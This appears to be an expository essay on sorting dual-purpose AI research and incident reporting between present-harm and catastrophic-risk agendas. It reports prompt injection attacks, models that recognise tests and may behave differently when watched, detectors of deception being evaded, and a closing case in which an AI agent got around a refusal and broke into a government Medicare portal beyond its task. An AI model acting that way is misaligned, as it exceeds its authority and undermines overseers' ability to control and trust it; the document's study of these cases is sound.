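# Classifying dual-purpose AI research as present-harm or catastrophic-risk work

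## What the comparison tries to measure

Research on the harms of artificial intelligence (AI) has two main traditions. Present-harm work, which many studies call "AI ethics", deals with harms that AI systems already cause, such as discrimination, loss of privacy and decisions that nobody takes responsibility for. Catastrophic-risk work, which many studies call "AI safety", deals with harm on a very large scale, such as people losing control of advanced AI systems, or a small group using one to build a weapon that kills thousands. Both traditions also build institutions, such as regulators and databases of accidents. People in both traditions have tried to find out which one has more papers or more money.

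Some work is dual-purpose, meaning it helps against both kinds of harm, which makes it hard to classify. If researchers learn to trace how a model reached an answer, an auditor could check whether a bank's model marks applicants down for their race, and a developer could check whether a model is deceiving its testers. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, mention both deception and discrimination as reasons for looking inside a model instead of judging it by its outputs alone.

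Dual-purpose differs from "dual-use", which describes something that people can use for good or ill. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) gives a clear case of dual-use, an AI system that scientists had built to design medicines and that other work showed could easily generate thousands of possible chemical weapons. That system is not dual-purpose, because designing medicines doesn't protect anyone from AI. A technique for finding the inputs that make a chatbot misbehave is dual-purpose because it helps defenders against either kind of harm, and it is also dual-use because it helps attackers.

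The two main definitions overlap because one is based on time and the other on size, so a harm can be both present and catastrophic. Silva and Oduro (2026) argue in *Whose Safety?* that anti-Black racism is catastrophic in its effects, and that the usual line between catastrophe and bias depends on whose harm is at stake. Anyone who accepted this would reclassify much of the research on racial discrimination as catastrophic-risk work. The term "catastrophic" is also used loosely. Swoboda and colleagues found that both believers in catastrophic AI risk and their critics use "catastrophic", "extreme" and "existential" interchangeably, usually to mean human extinction.

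### Safety, ethics and existential safety

Critch and Krueger (2020) gave an early explanation of the overlap in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*. They asked how each of twenty-nine directions of technical research might help humanity avoid extinction, which is what they mean by existential safety. They did not limit the list to work with that aim, and they expected people to pursue many of the directions for unrelated reasons.

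Critch and Krueger make three claims about how existential safety relates to the problems of existing systems. First, the AI systems of 2020 were too limited to threaten human survival. Second, those systems did raise safety problems, and the solutions might carry over to stronger systems. For example, self-driving cars can kill individual people. A method for keeping them safe contributes to existential safety if it also works on much more capable systems. If it fails on those systems, it may give people a false sense of security and so make things worse later. Third, fairness, accountability and transparency are often not considered safety problems, since they seldom put anyone in direct physical danger, but Critch and Krueger expect that this could change if AI comes to have far more influence over the world. The ethics of governing AI could then become a matter of survival, much as a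 badly governed human institution can endanger the public.

The claim about the systems of the day is now the most outdated. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) records that several companies released models in 2025 with extra safeguards because tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. This falls short of a threat of extinction, but it means that "present system" and "catastrophic risk" are no longer clearly separate categories.

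How much a paper on car safety contributes to existential safety depends on whether its method will generalise, which nobody can tell from the abstract. People disagree about how far such work transfers. Critch and Krueger also noticed that most work relevant to existential safety is relevant to smaller problems too, so researchers tend to explain it through the smaller problems, which are more concrete. They thought this was "a feature, not a bug", because it invites collaboration. But it makes abstracts harder to sort, because a reader will see the small application and may never learn of the large one.

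### The wide and narrow senses of "AI safety"

Harding and Kirk-Giannini distinguish two views of what counts as AI safety. On the broad view, which they defend, a project belongs to the field if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI systems, so research on bias and privacy counts. On the narrow view, the field is wholly or mainly about catastrophic harm from future systems. They think the choice matters in practice because a field's boundaries influence whom policymakers treat as an expert and which projects get priority.

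Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) use the wide sense of safety in *AI Safety for Everyone*, and they object to equating safety with existential risk. They reviewed 383 papers, most of them peer-reviewed. The largest group dealt with noise and outliers, which can make models fail when their data are messy. Few people would regard that work as preventing an existential catastrophe. Silva and Oduro use a narrow sense, in which safety is research on aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable systems against risks such as misuse, loss of control and catastrophe, and ethics is a separate class. They dislike this definition but adopt it because it determines which risks trigger action inside AI companies.

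The label can also change within one series of publications. The 2025 edition of the *International AI Safety Report* covered bias, environmental effects, privacy and copyright, but Bengio and colleagues narrowed the 2026 edition to risks that arise at the frontier of AI capability.

Silva and Oduro put safety at 6.4% of accepted papers in 2025 at ten conferences on machine learning, language processing and AI ethics. *Brainrot* (2026), a paper about loss of skills and addiction as risks of AI, gives about 12% for the same year at leading AI conferences. The two sets of conferences only partly overlap, so different definitions of safety probably account for only part of the difference.

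### Why people count

Critics of catastrophic-risk work often argue that talent, funding and attention are finite, and that concern with unlikely disasters draws them away from people AI is already hurting. Roytburg and Miller (2025) call this the Distraction Argument in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*. Swoboda and colleagues reconstruct the version that appears in the press, in which talk of existential risk distracts from real harms because it feeds hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy debates while they ask to regulate themselves, allows companies to steer discussion toward the future, and leads politicians to legislate for systems that do not exist yet.

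Swoboda and colleagues doubt the causal steps in the argument. Investment in generative AI rose nearly eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion, but they think the release of ChatGPT explains this more simply than talk of extinction does. More investment might also pay for both kinds of work, so the argument holds only if total funding is more or less fixed, or at least if one side's gain comes out of the other's share. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) cites an experiment by Hoes and Gilardi in which people who read about existential risk became more worried about catastrophe and no less worried about current harms. But a funder with a set budget may have to choose between the two, and the experiment did not test that.

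One way to look for displacement is to compare shares of papers and money. Silva and Oduro found that safety grew from 0.5% of accepted papers in 2020 to 6.4% in 2025 and overtook ethics, with 1,282 papers against 1,213. But ethics papers also rose, from 318 to 1,213, and kept a share of between 5% and 7%, so it is less clear that safety displaced ethics. At the machine-learning and language conferences alone, the ethics share did fall, to 4.2%. Ethics might have grown faster without the boom in safety, but a count of papers cannot settle that because it does not show what researchers would otherwise have done.

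The opposing argument is that catastrophic risk is neglected. It comes from a method of choosing problems that is common among people who try to do as much good as possible with a career or a donation. Todd argues in *A 15-year search for the world's most pressing problem* that an extra person achieves most on a problem that is big, solvable and neglected. 80,000 Hours, the career advice organisation Todd writes for, relies on comparisons of resources in its rankings. Its *How to make a difference*, for instance, argues for working on factory farming partly on the grounds that it receives a thousand times less funding than global health. For AI, Sulzhenko's *What do I mean by AI Safety?* quotes an 80,000 Hours estimate that only a few thousand people focus on the most important risks from highly general AI, about as many as work for one conservation charity, the Nature Conservancy.

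Counts of papers are also used to argue that catastrophic-risk research is neglected, but these counts can mix the two senses of "safety". *Still a drop in the bucket*, from Georgetown University's Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), describes AI safety research as a tiny part of AI research, and DailyAI's *Just 2% of AI research is looking at safety* (2024) gave the share for 2017 to 2022 in its headline. Semafor's *Despite the AI safety hype, a new study finds little research* reported that the researchers had chosen the broad definition, and ETO's *The state of global AI safety research* lists algorithmic fairness and gender bias among the notable clusters in the count. The 2% therefore includes present-harm work. It is at best a rough ceiling on the catastrophic-risk share, and it is equally good evidence that present harms are neglected.

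The 2% figure is also too old to quote as current. *How much of ML research is about AI safety?* reports that the safety share at three leading machine-learning conferences rose from 0.3% in 2019 to 8.3% in 2026. Those conferences are selective and are only part of AI research, so the 8.3% does not contradict the 2%.

Some people who argue that AI safety is neglected specify which work they mean. In a forum discussion of 80,000 Hours' AI profile, *Preventing an AI-related catastrophe*, one contributor calls AI safety "hugely neglected" but limits the claim to existential safety, excluding broader ethics and safety work, much of which the contributor considers not very relevant to extinction. This is consistent, but it settles the hard question of which work counts by definition. Present-harm researchers also claim that their area is neglected. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025)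 finds that companies concentrate on aligning and testing models before release, while the effects on users and society go largely unstudied.

People can use the same data set to support both complaints. Of the 2,182 safety papers that Silva and Oduro confirmed across the six years, only 28 concern control of AI systems, scheming and deception, tests for dangerous capabilities, or biological risk. Someone who fears distraction can correctly quote the 6.4%, while someone who fears neglect can correctly quote the 28. Most of the remaining papers are about interpretability (understanding how models work internally), red-teaming (attacking a model on purpose to find its faults) and training models to behave as intended, and much of that work could serve either side.

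### The steps of a count

Anyone making the comparison chooses a body of papers or grants, defines the categories, labels each item, decides what to do with items that fit both, and compares the totals. Each step involves a choice, and Silva and Oduro's study shows how much the early choices can matter.

The comparison covers papers that ten conferences accepted from 2020 to 2025, 69,290 of them with usable abstracts. Over the whole period, ethics leads safety by 4,226 papers to 2,182. In 2025 alone, safety leads by 69 papers, or by 419 if the three ethics conferences are excluded. So the choice of years can reverse the order even if every paper's classification stays the same. The choice of sources also matters. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh point out that their review leaves out online forums where much of the discussion of AI safety takes place, and a count of conference papers also omits them.

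There is no official list of categories. ETO's *How we define AI safety tools* says its researchers had to write their own definition because no authoritative one existed. Silva and Oduro treat the definitions as their main design decision. Their scheme has four classes: ethics, safety, general machine learning, and a reliability class for robustness, uncertainty and explanation in narrow or deployed models. The reliability class takes a body of possibly dual-purpose work out of both the ethics and safety classes.

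Researchers who count papers by category write a coding rule, which tells a person or a program how to classify each paper. Silva and Oduro had a language model read each title and abstract and pick exactly one class, based on the paper's main focus. Under such a rule, a paper that serves both sides is counted on one side or on neither, and the totals do not show that anyone had to decide. Roytburg and Miller, who were studying how rarely the two communities write papers together, kept a mixed group. They sorted 6,442 papers into 2,874 on safety, 2,959 on ethics and 609 that were mixed.

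In Roytburg and Miller's data, ethics leads by 85 papers, but 609 papers fall in the middle group. If that group had fewer than 85 papers, ethics would stay ahead however they were assigned. With 609, which side leads can depend on how those papers are assigned, though the study's own labels place them on neither side alone. For any such comparison, the question is when the result depends on where the mixed work is put.

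## How interpretability, robustness and evaluations serve both agendas

Much of the dual-purpose technical work is in interpretability, robustness or evaluation. But a tool that works well against a present harm may do little against a catastrophe, and vice versa.

### Interpretability

Researchers use words like "interpretability" and "explainability" for two different activities. One is explaining a decision to the person it affects. If a bank's model turns down a loan, the applicant wants to know which facts counted against her and whether she can contest them. A researcher can vary the facts, see how the model's answer changes, and write a short list of reasons for the applicant, her lawyer or a regulator. The list is of little use for preventing a catastrophe, because it covers one decision and doesn't show what happened inside the model.

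The other activity is analysing a model's internal representations. A language model turns text into long lists of numbers, called activations, and passes them through many layers of calculation before it produces a word. Researchers look for patterns in the activations that track something meaningful, such as whether a statement is true. They then alter the pattern and check whether the output changes, because a pattern can be present without affecting the output.

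Silva and Oduro classify work on explanations for affected people as ethics, and work on how models represent things or reason as safety, even if the model is a toy. This puts 761 interpretability papers in the safety class and 31 explanation papers in the ethics class. The rule describes the two activities well, but researchers now also analyze models' internals to study discrimination.

Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, tested language models as screeners of job applicants. They gave each model the same résumés under names that signalled different races and genders, and compared how often it recommended an interview. In simple tests, written instructions not to discriminate kept interview rates nearly equal across groups. When they added realistic details, such as a company's name and culture or an instruction to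 accept only the top 10% of candidates, interview rates differed by up to 12%, favouring Black over white candidates and women over men. The models' written reasoning showed no sign of this bias and gave neutral reasons for the decisions.

Karvonen and Marks then edited the activations. At each layer they averaged the activations over texts about one group, r₊, and over texts about the other, r₋. They subtracted one average from the other and divided by the standard deviation σ, plus a tiny constant ε that prevents division by zero:

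d = (r₊ − r₋) / (σ + ε)

The result is a direction that tracks race or gender. They scaled it to length one, which gives u, and found the midpoint b between the two groups' average positions along u. When the model reads a new application, the edit moves each activation v to that midpoint:

v′ = v + (b − v·u)u

The model still processes the whole application, but its activations now have the same value for everyone along the direction that separated the groups. The gap in interview rates usually fell below 1% and always below 2.5%. Scores on a general knowledge test dropped by less than 0.5% for some models and by 1% to 3.7% for others. Karvonen and Marks had taken the direction from a separate, synthetic set of examples, and it still worked on real résumés, including ones where only a college affiliation hinted at race. This makes the result more convincing than if they had tuned the fix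 to the test.

An employer that runs an open model can apply this edit itself. An outside auditor would need access to the model's activations, which companies selling closed models rarely give, and a rejected applicant cannot use the edit at all.

The same calculation works for other concepts. If researchers average over honest and dishonest statements instead of over two groups of applicants, they get a direction for honesty, which interests people who worry that a capable model might deceive its developers. The survey *Mechanistic Interpretability for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026) lists detecting deception, reducing toxic output and studying stereotypes as uses of one family of methods.

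Anthropic has analysed the internals of its Claude models to study whether they recognise tests, a question close to deception. A model that behaved well only during tests could pass all of them and still be dangerous. The forum post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) describes the procedure for Claude Mythos 5.2. An investigator with interpretability tools reviews the transcript of each automated test, and a judge model scores it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the internal readings connect awareness of the test to a concrete choice the model made. For Mythos 5.2, 43% of transcripts scored 6 or more, against 36% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 32% for Claude Opus 5.

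A model can be aware that it is being tested without having a hidden goal. cheema also objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how much, or in which direction, this awareness changed the model's behaviour, so a reader can't tell whether the model would behave worse outside the tests. Anthropic accepts part of this objection. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), the company says that the model's real-world behaviour is harder to predict because it often suspects it is being tested.

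Success against hiring bias is only weak evidence that these methods will catch deception. Karvonen and Marks could make as many matched résumés as they liked and check their edit against interview rates, but nobody has a comparable set of confirmed cases in which a capable model tried to deceive people. The hiring task also doesn't reward a model for concealing what it has inferred about race, whereas concealment is central to deception. According to the survey, detectors of false statements are reasonably accurate but struggle when the deception is sophisticated or when training has taught the model to evade them.

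A finding can also matter more to people who fear deception than to people who fight discrimination. Fuentes and Mueller (2026), in *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?*, looked for bias inside three small open models. They found a direction for user expertise by subtracting the average activations for novices' sentences from the average for experts' sentences. Moving the activations along this direction changed hiring decisions. One model recommended hiring 49.6% of candidates normally, 74.6% after a push toward "expert" and 24.8% after a push the other way. They report that demographic details alone shifted users along this direction, but found no significant difference in hiring rates between demographic groups.

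A bias inside a model that changes no outcome may be of little use to a regulator who enforces discrimination law, but it interests someone worried about deception because it shows a gap between the model's internals and its behaviour. The regulator still shouldn't dismiss it entirely, since Karvonen and Marks saw models that looked fair in simple tests become biased in realistic ones. Fuentes and Mueller found no significant differences by race or gender on average, but they report significant differences between demographic groups within particular occupations.

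A model's bias may also lie outside the pattern that a researcher thinks to edit. In *Measuring Mechanistic Independence* (2025), removing internal features reduced bias in predictions about people's professions by only 6% to 34%. The most influential features responded to formal, academic and technical language, which stood in for stereotypes about competence.

### Robustness

Robustness researchers study whether a model keeps working when conditions change or someone tries to make it fail. The older work is on narrow models, which do one job, such as recognising objects in photographs.

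One problem for such models is distribution shift, where the data a model encounters in use differ from its training data. A model that learned to read scans at one hospital may do worse at another with different equipment. Researchers measure the drop in performance by testing the model on changed data, then alter the training to reduce it. This work produces a more robust model and often a benchmark, a standard test for comparing methods. It reduces present harm directly, because the hospital misreads fewer scans. It also improves fairness if the people missing from the training data belong to a particular group.

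Adversarial images are another problem. An attacker changes the pixels of an image so slightly that a person would hardly notice, and the model misreads it. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh list a defence based on robust optimisation among the most cited work in this area. In its usual form, the developer looks for model settings θ that solve

min over θ of the average of [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

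Here x is an image, y is its correct label, δ is the attacker's change, ε is the largest change allowed and L is the model's error. The developer wants the error to stay low even under the worst allowed change.

This method relies on two conditions that are missing when someone misuses a chatbot. The attacker can change the image only by ε, but a person writing to a chatbot can write anything. Each image also has one correct label, whereas the right answer to a question about a virus may depend on who is asking and why. So a classifier's resistance to small pixel changes is poor evidence about a chatbot's resistance to misuse. But both kinds of model can fail outside their training conditions, which matters to people who worry about catastrophe because nobody can train a powerful system on every situation it will meet.

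For language models, much of the work on robustness is about misuse. Developers decide which requests a model should refuse, and red-teamers try to get the model to help anyway and record how often they succeed. Developers then train the model further or add classifiers, separate programs that screen requests and answers. This work helps prevent fraud and stalking as well as weapons building, because a technique that gets around the safeguards often works on many subjects.

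Progress on misuse can still be uneven. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, the company's report on its tests of the model, compares it with its predecessor in long conversations on harmful subjects. The newer model did better on biological weapons but worse on tracking and surveillance and on influence operations. A single measure of resistance to misuse would have hidden this difference.

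Some safeguards are designed to cover only one area. Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 share an underlying model, but Fable has classifiers that block high-risk cybersecurity tasks and most biology research. The classifiers don't address unfair hiring advice. They also hinder legitimate biologists, whose organisations have to apply for access to Mythos. However, Help Net Security reports that Anthropic recorded about 40% fewer biology blocks than with the previous version.

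Safeguards can add to present harm. Silva and Oduro cite papers which found that removing toxic language from models, filtering hate speech and alignment training (training models to behave as intended) harmed racialised users, especially speakers of African American English. *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring* (2026) reports that language models favour female and Black candidates and penalise disabled ones. If these findings hold generally, a study that counts alignment training as protective work for both agendas would overstate its benefits.

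Work on prompt injection more plausibly serves both agendas. An attacker hides instructions in a document or web page that an AI system will read while working for someone else. The attacker might steal that person's data today, and could do far more damage through a system that controlled a laboratory or a power station. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often* gives results from Gray Swan, a startup that tests AI systems. Across 15 attacks, the probability of compromise was 94.3% for one Nvidia model and 2.3% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

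Silva and Oduro classify work on adversarial robustness as reliability when it concerns narrow vision models and as safety when it concerns language models or agents. The technical differences are a good reason to separate the two. But under their rule, resistance to misuse counts only as safety, even when the misuse is fraud.

### What the safety literature addresses

Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh's review covers both the older and the newer kinds of robustness, among other topics. They searched Web of Science and Scopus, two large indexes of academic papers, for titles, abstracts and keywords that combined a term for AI, a word beginning "safe", "robust" or "align", and a term for some stage in a system's life, from design to removal. The search closed on 1 November 2023 and produced 2,666 papers. They found another 117 by following citations from 11 influential papers. After screening titles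 and abstracts and reading the remaining papers in full, they kept 383. They dropped papers that were not mainly about AI, were not clearly motivated by a need for safe AI, or applied only to one special use.

These 383 papers fall into eight groups according to the risk each addressed. The largest group covers noise and outliers, followed by lack of monitoring, misspecification (designers get a system's requirements wrong) and lack of control enforcement (a system's goals differ from what people want). The other groups cover unsafe exploration (a system does damage while learning by trial and error), adversarial attacks, data that change over time, and undesirable behaviour such as resisting correction. This last group is the smallest and contains the papers directly about existential risk. Kasirzadeh (2025) adds in *From Doomsday to Due Diligence* that roughly two-thirds of the 383 papers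 propose or test concrete ways of reducing a risk.

The choice of search words partly explains this result, since a search for "robust" will return many papers about noisy data. The review also mostly excludes preprints, and it ends before the steep growth in safety papers that Silva and Oduro measured at conferences in 2024 and 2025. So it is good evidence about the peer-reviewed literature up to late 2023, but weaker evidence about the field now.

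It is also unreliable as a count of who works on what. The group on control enforcement includes research on agents that tamper with their own reward signal, and on training that accidentally produces a system with its own goals. Both are standard worries about loss of control, whether or not a paper mentions extinction. The group on lack of monitoring combines privacy violations with attempts to reverse-engineer neural networks. There could therefore be few papers about extinction but many more that would help prevent it.

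Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh argue in the review for an idea of safety that is open to people with different motives and views about the future. They think that tying safety to existential risk shuts out researchers who work on safety for other reasons, misleads the public by suggesting that safety is only about extreme scenarios, and leads people who doubt those scenarios to resist safety measures. They compare AI safety with safety engineering in fields such as aviation and nuclear power, where people also deal with noise, attacks and loss of control. They do not want to drop existential risk from the field.

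One objection is that fixes for present systems will not scale to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Kasirzadeh replies that aircraft inspection also started small and improved over decades as people learned from failures. This is the weakest part of the case, because people can learn only from failures they survive, and those who fear catastrophe doubt that everyone would survive. Another objection is that talk of extinction usefully attracts attention and money. Her reply to this is stronger. She accepts that a focus on extinction has value, but thinks it becomes counterproductive when it crowds out other research or damages public trust. She also thinks visible short-term benefits can help justify long-term spending.

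Kasirzadeh's proposals include mandatory robustness testing for AI in critical settings and public investment in open tools for interpretability and red-teaming. Both the present-harm and catastrophic-risk sides could support these. But a definition that covers both agendas doesn't help compare them, because it puts all their work in one category.

### Evaluations

An evaluation is a test of what an AI system can do or tends to do. Researchers write a set of tasks, run the model on them and report a score. A company or regulator can use a bias test to find out whether a model treats groups differently, or a dangerous-capability test to find out whether it would help someone make a weapon.

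Developers now publish present-harm and catastrophic-risk evaluations in one document. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5, dated 22 September 2026, covers bias, child safety, mental health and election integrity as well as resistance to misuse, cyberattack skills, and chemical and biological weapons. The company concluded that the model could help with known weapons but not with creating new ones. The model performed about as well as its predecessor on bias and election integrity. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, published three weeks earlier, covers the same mix of topics.

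A study of spending could fairly easily assign the cost of the specialised parts of this testing to one side or the other. An expert on pathogens works on catastrophic risk, and a set of questions about racial stereotypes is present-harm work. The shared parts don't clearly belong to either side. The software that runs the model through thousands of conversations works the same way whatever they are about, and Anthropic used the same kind of long-conversation test for surveillance and biological weapons. Some single tests also fit both sides. Anthropic measured how well the model could plan and run a simulated influence campaign, an ability that could be used to interfere in next year's election or to manipulate people on a scale that threatens a whole society.

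Suppose a company spends $10 million testing a model: $2 million on bias tests, which only concern present harm, $3 million on weapons tests, which only concern catastrophe, and $5 million on staff and software for both. The present-harm share could be anything from 20% to 70%, depending on how the $5 million is divided. The company would need all of that $5 million even if it stopped one set of tests. A complete record of staff hours wouldn't settle the division, because an engineer who spends a day repairing the shared software has worked for both sets of tests all day. An accountant could divide the $5 million by the number of tests or by computing time, but the answers would differ, and neither would establish what the money was for.

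Work by outside testers is also hard to classify. Gray Swan's public tracker has 17 indicators, including ideological bias and resistance to prompt injection, and the firm also tests safeguards against chemical and biological misuse. UA.News reports that the company says it funds its public assessments itself, so a coder can't classify them by an outside sponsor's purpose.

Researchers working on present harms and those working on catastrophic risks can share tools more easily than results. Tests for dangerous capabilities are meant to measure the most a model can do, so testers may use a version with weaker refusals, as Anthropic did in its influence-campaign test. Bias tests measure how the released model treats ordinary users. A reassuring result on one question is therefore almost no evidence on the other.

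Both groups depend on tests that resemble real use. Kumari's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* describes a November 2026 Anthropic paper which argued that single-prompt tests and refusal rates may not show how models behave in real situations. Karvonen and Marks had found a similar problem in hiring, where gaps appeared only after they added realistic detail. If a model can tell that it is being tested, results on both present harms and catastrophic risks could be unreliable. Research on making tests realistic may therefore serve both agendas more fully than most of the tests do.

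### How often abstracts mention harm to people

Silva and Oduro recorded whether each safety abstract mentions any harm that AI causes to people or social groups, even in one sentence. They did not count generic references to "harmful content" or mentions of catastrophic risk alone. The share of abstracts that mention such harm differs widely between subdomains.

| Subdomain of safety research | Papers | Abstracts that mention harm to people |
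|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 761 | 2% |
| Scalable oversight (supervising systems whose work people cannot fully check) | 113 | 5% |
| Adversarial robustness | 127 | 7% |
| Safeguards | 124 | 8% |
| Alignment training | 398 | 17% |
| Red-teaming | 422 | 22% |
| Harm and trustworthiness evaluations | 91 | 26% |
| Auditing and third-party evaluation | 13 | 46% |

Auditing is as much an institutional activity as a technical one. Its 46% figure represents only about six of 13 abstracts, so changing one or two labels in the same direction would shift it by about 8 or 15 percentage points. The figures for interpretability and red-teaming are based on many more papers.

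These percentages measure what authors say about their work, not what other people can do with the results. Karvonen and Marks took their editing method from earlier research on changing models' activations. An abstract introducing such a method need not mention job applicants, so a coder who read only that abstract could not know that the method would later reduce bias in hiring. Coders can also make the opposite error, because an author can mention discrimination and then present a method that does nothing to reduce it.

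The coding rule also lowers the figures. Silva and Oduro classify work on social bias in language models as ethics unless a paper treats it mainly as a safety problem of frontier models. A paper like the one by Fuentes and Mueller would probably count as ethics, although it consists almost entirely of analysis of a model's internals. The 2% is calculated on the safety class, so it leaves out many of the interpretability papers most likely to mention harm to people.

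The other 98% of interpretability authors did not necessarily have catastrophe in mind, since 37% of abstracts across the whole safety class describe no harm of any kind.

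## How incident reporting and governance capacity serve both agendas

A regulator that collects reports of AI failures can learn about discrimination from some and loss of control from others, and the same staff can read both. But lawmakers decide which failures companies must report, and that decision largely determines which agenda the reports will help.

### How a report travels

An incident report starts when a person or company notices that an AI system has done harm. They decide whether the event is serious enough to report and, if so, send an account of it to a regulator or a database. Staff there check the account, ask for more facts and may order a change. If other companies could make the same mistake, they need to hear about it too.

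The European Union's AI Act sets out this route in detail for "high-risk" systems, such as software that chooses job candidates or forms part of a medical device. Article 73 requires the provider, usually the company that developed the system and sells it under its own name, to notify the market supervisor in the country where the incident happened. The provider must report once it has found that the system caused the incident, or probably did, and no later than 15 days after learning of the incident. The limit is 10 days if someone has died and two days if the incident has seriously disrupted critical infrastructure. A provider that doesn't yet have all the facts can send an incomplete report and finish it later.

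The provider then has to investigate and correct the fault. Until it has told the authorities, it must not change the system in a way that could obscure the cause. The supervisor has seven days to act and must inform the European Commission, the EU's executive, immediately. If the incident breached people's fundamental rights, the supervisor also informs the public bodies that protect those rights. An equality body could therefore learn about a biased hiring tool from a report by the tool's developer.

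The European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025) gives the aims of reporting as detecting risks early, ensuring accountability, acting quickly and building public trust. People concerned with either present harms or catastrophic risks could want all of these. Deadlines, investigators who can read a system's logs and a place to send reports are useful whether the system has unlawfully rejected an applicant or attacked a power station.

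The duty was due to begin in August 2026, but Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, now gives start dates of 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

### What counts as an incident

The European Commission's *Article 3* contains the AI Act's definitions. An incident is "serious" if an AI system directly or indirectly leads to any of these outcomes:

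- the death of a person, or serious harm to a person's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU law that protects fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

There is no minimum number of victims, so unlawful discrimination against one applicant could qualify as an incident. A disaster that killed thousands would also qualify, but only after it happened.

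Under Article 73 of the AI Act, providers of medical devices, and of some other systems that already have equivalent reporting duties under other EU laws, need to report only breaches of fundamental rights. A count of AI Act reports would therefore include discrimination by a diagnostic device but not any deaths it caused.

Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models have a separate duty to report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office. The European Commission (2025) left that duty out of its draft guidance on high-risk systems.

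California chose a different definition in its law on frontier models, SB 53, which it enacted in September 2025. AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) reproduces the text. The law applies to developers that train models using more than 10²⁶ calculations, and it requires them to report any "critical safety incident", which means one of four things:

- someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), changes them or steals them, and death or injury results
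- a "catastrophic risk" materialises and causes harm
- the developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury
- a model deceives its developer in order to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, and in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

A "catastrophic risk" is a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute materially to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

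This definition doesn't include discrimination at any scale. But the clause on deception covers warning signs, so a developer may have to report an event that hurt nobody. Developers must also state whether an incident involved internal use of a model.

A developer has 15 days from discovering an incident to report it to California's Office of Emergency Services, or 24 hours to tell a suitable authority if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Members of the public can also report incidents. The reports are exempt from the state's public records law, and from 2027 the office will publish only an anonymised, combined summary each year, so an outside researcher couldn't classify the incidents individually.

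Voluntary databases use broader definitions. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, defines an AI incident as an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads to harm, including violations of labour rights and harm to communities. The harm need not be serious. An event that could plausibly lead to such harm is a "hazard". *AI incident notification in the EU AI Act* points out that the OECD also calls the worst serious incidents "AI disasters". The OECD's definitions therefore range from near misses to catastrophes. The AI Incident Database, a public collection to which anyone can submit reports, also accepts near misses.

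The Commission wants the EU's monitoring to match the OECD's wherever possible. According to the law firm Freshfields, the relevant OECD work is its AI Incidents Monitor and Common Reporting Framework. The EU and OECD still differ over near misses, as some hypothetical cases illustrate.

| Event | "Serious incident" in the EU | "Critical safety incident" in California | OECD |
|---|---|---|---|
| A hiring system unlawfully rejects women | Yes | No | Incident |
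| A frontier model deceives its developer to escape monitoring, and nobody is hurt | No | Yes, if it shows a materially higher catastrophic risk | Hazard |
| A frontier model gives expert help with the release of a virus that kills 60 people | Yes, though probably under the separate duty for general-purpose models | Yes | Incident |

SB 53's definition sorts incidents by agenda more clearly than the EU's does. The EU definition covers present harm and any catastrophe that has already occurred, but it misses much of the early evidence that people worried about catastrophe want most.

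### An AI agent and a Medicare portal

An event in June 2026 falls between these definitions. OpenAI had assigned an AI agent, a system that carries out multi-step tasks without a person directing each step, to research public spending on medicine. TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* reports that the task was part of an internal evaluation of the agent's abilities.

Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses nearly 100 pages of emails and text messages, which the Australian government released to parliament, to reconstruct what followed. The agent lacked the safeguards that public models usually have. It first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then turned to a portal that publishes statistics about Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and found a way to run commands on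 the server without a password. It read parts of internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file on the server.

The present harm in this incident appears to have been a break-in to a government server and the cost of dealing with it. OpenAI told the Australian agency that it had found no evidence of access to patient records, personal information or credentials. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that the company described the information as including aggregate health statistics and internal file names, and that the acting prime minister, Richard Marles, called the impact "relatively minor". A coder who relied on news coverage might still record the incident as a privacy breach, because Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) lists it among Australian data breaches, including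 one in which hackers compromised the data of about 9.7 million customers of the health insurer Medibank.

People who worry about loss of control would find the event more important than its damage suggests. The agent had an ordinary research task, and when the portal refused it some information, it got around the refusal, though nobody had asked it to break into anything. This is evidence that an agent can exceed its authority while doing harmless work, which matters more as agents become more capable. But it is only one case, and the agent lacked safeguards that public models have.

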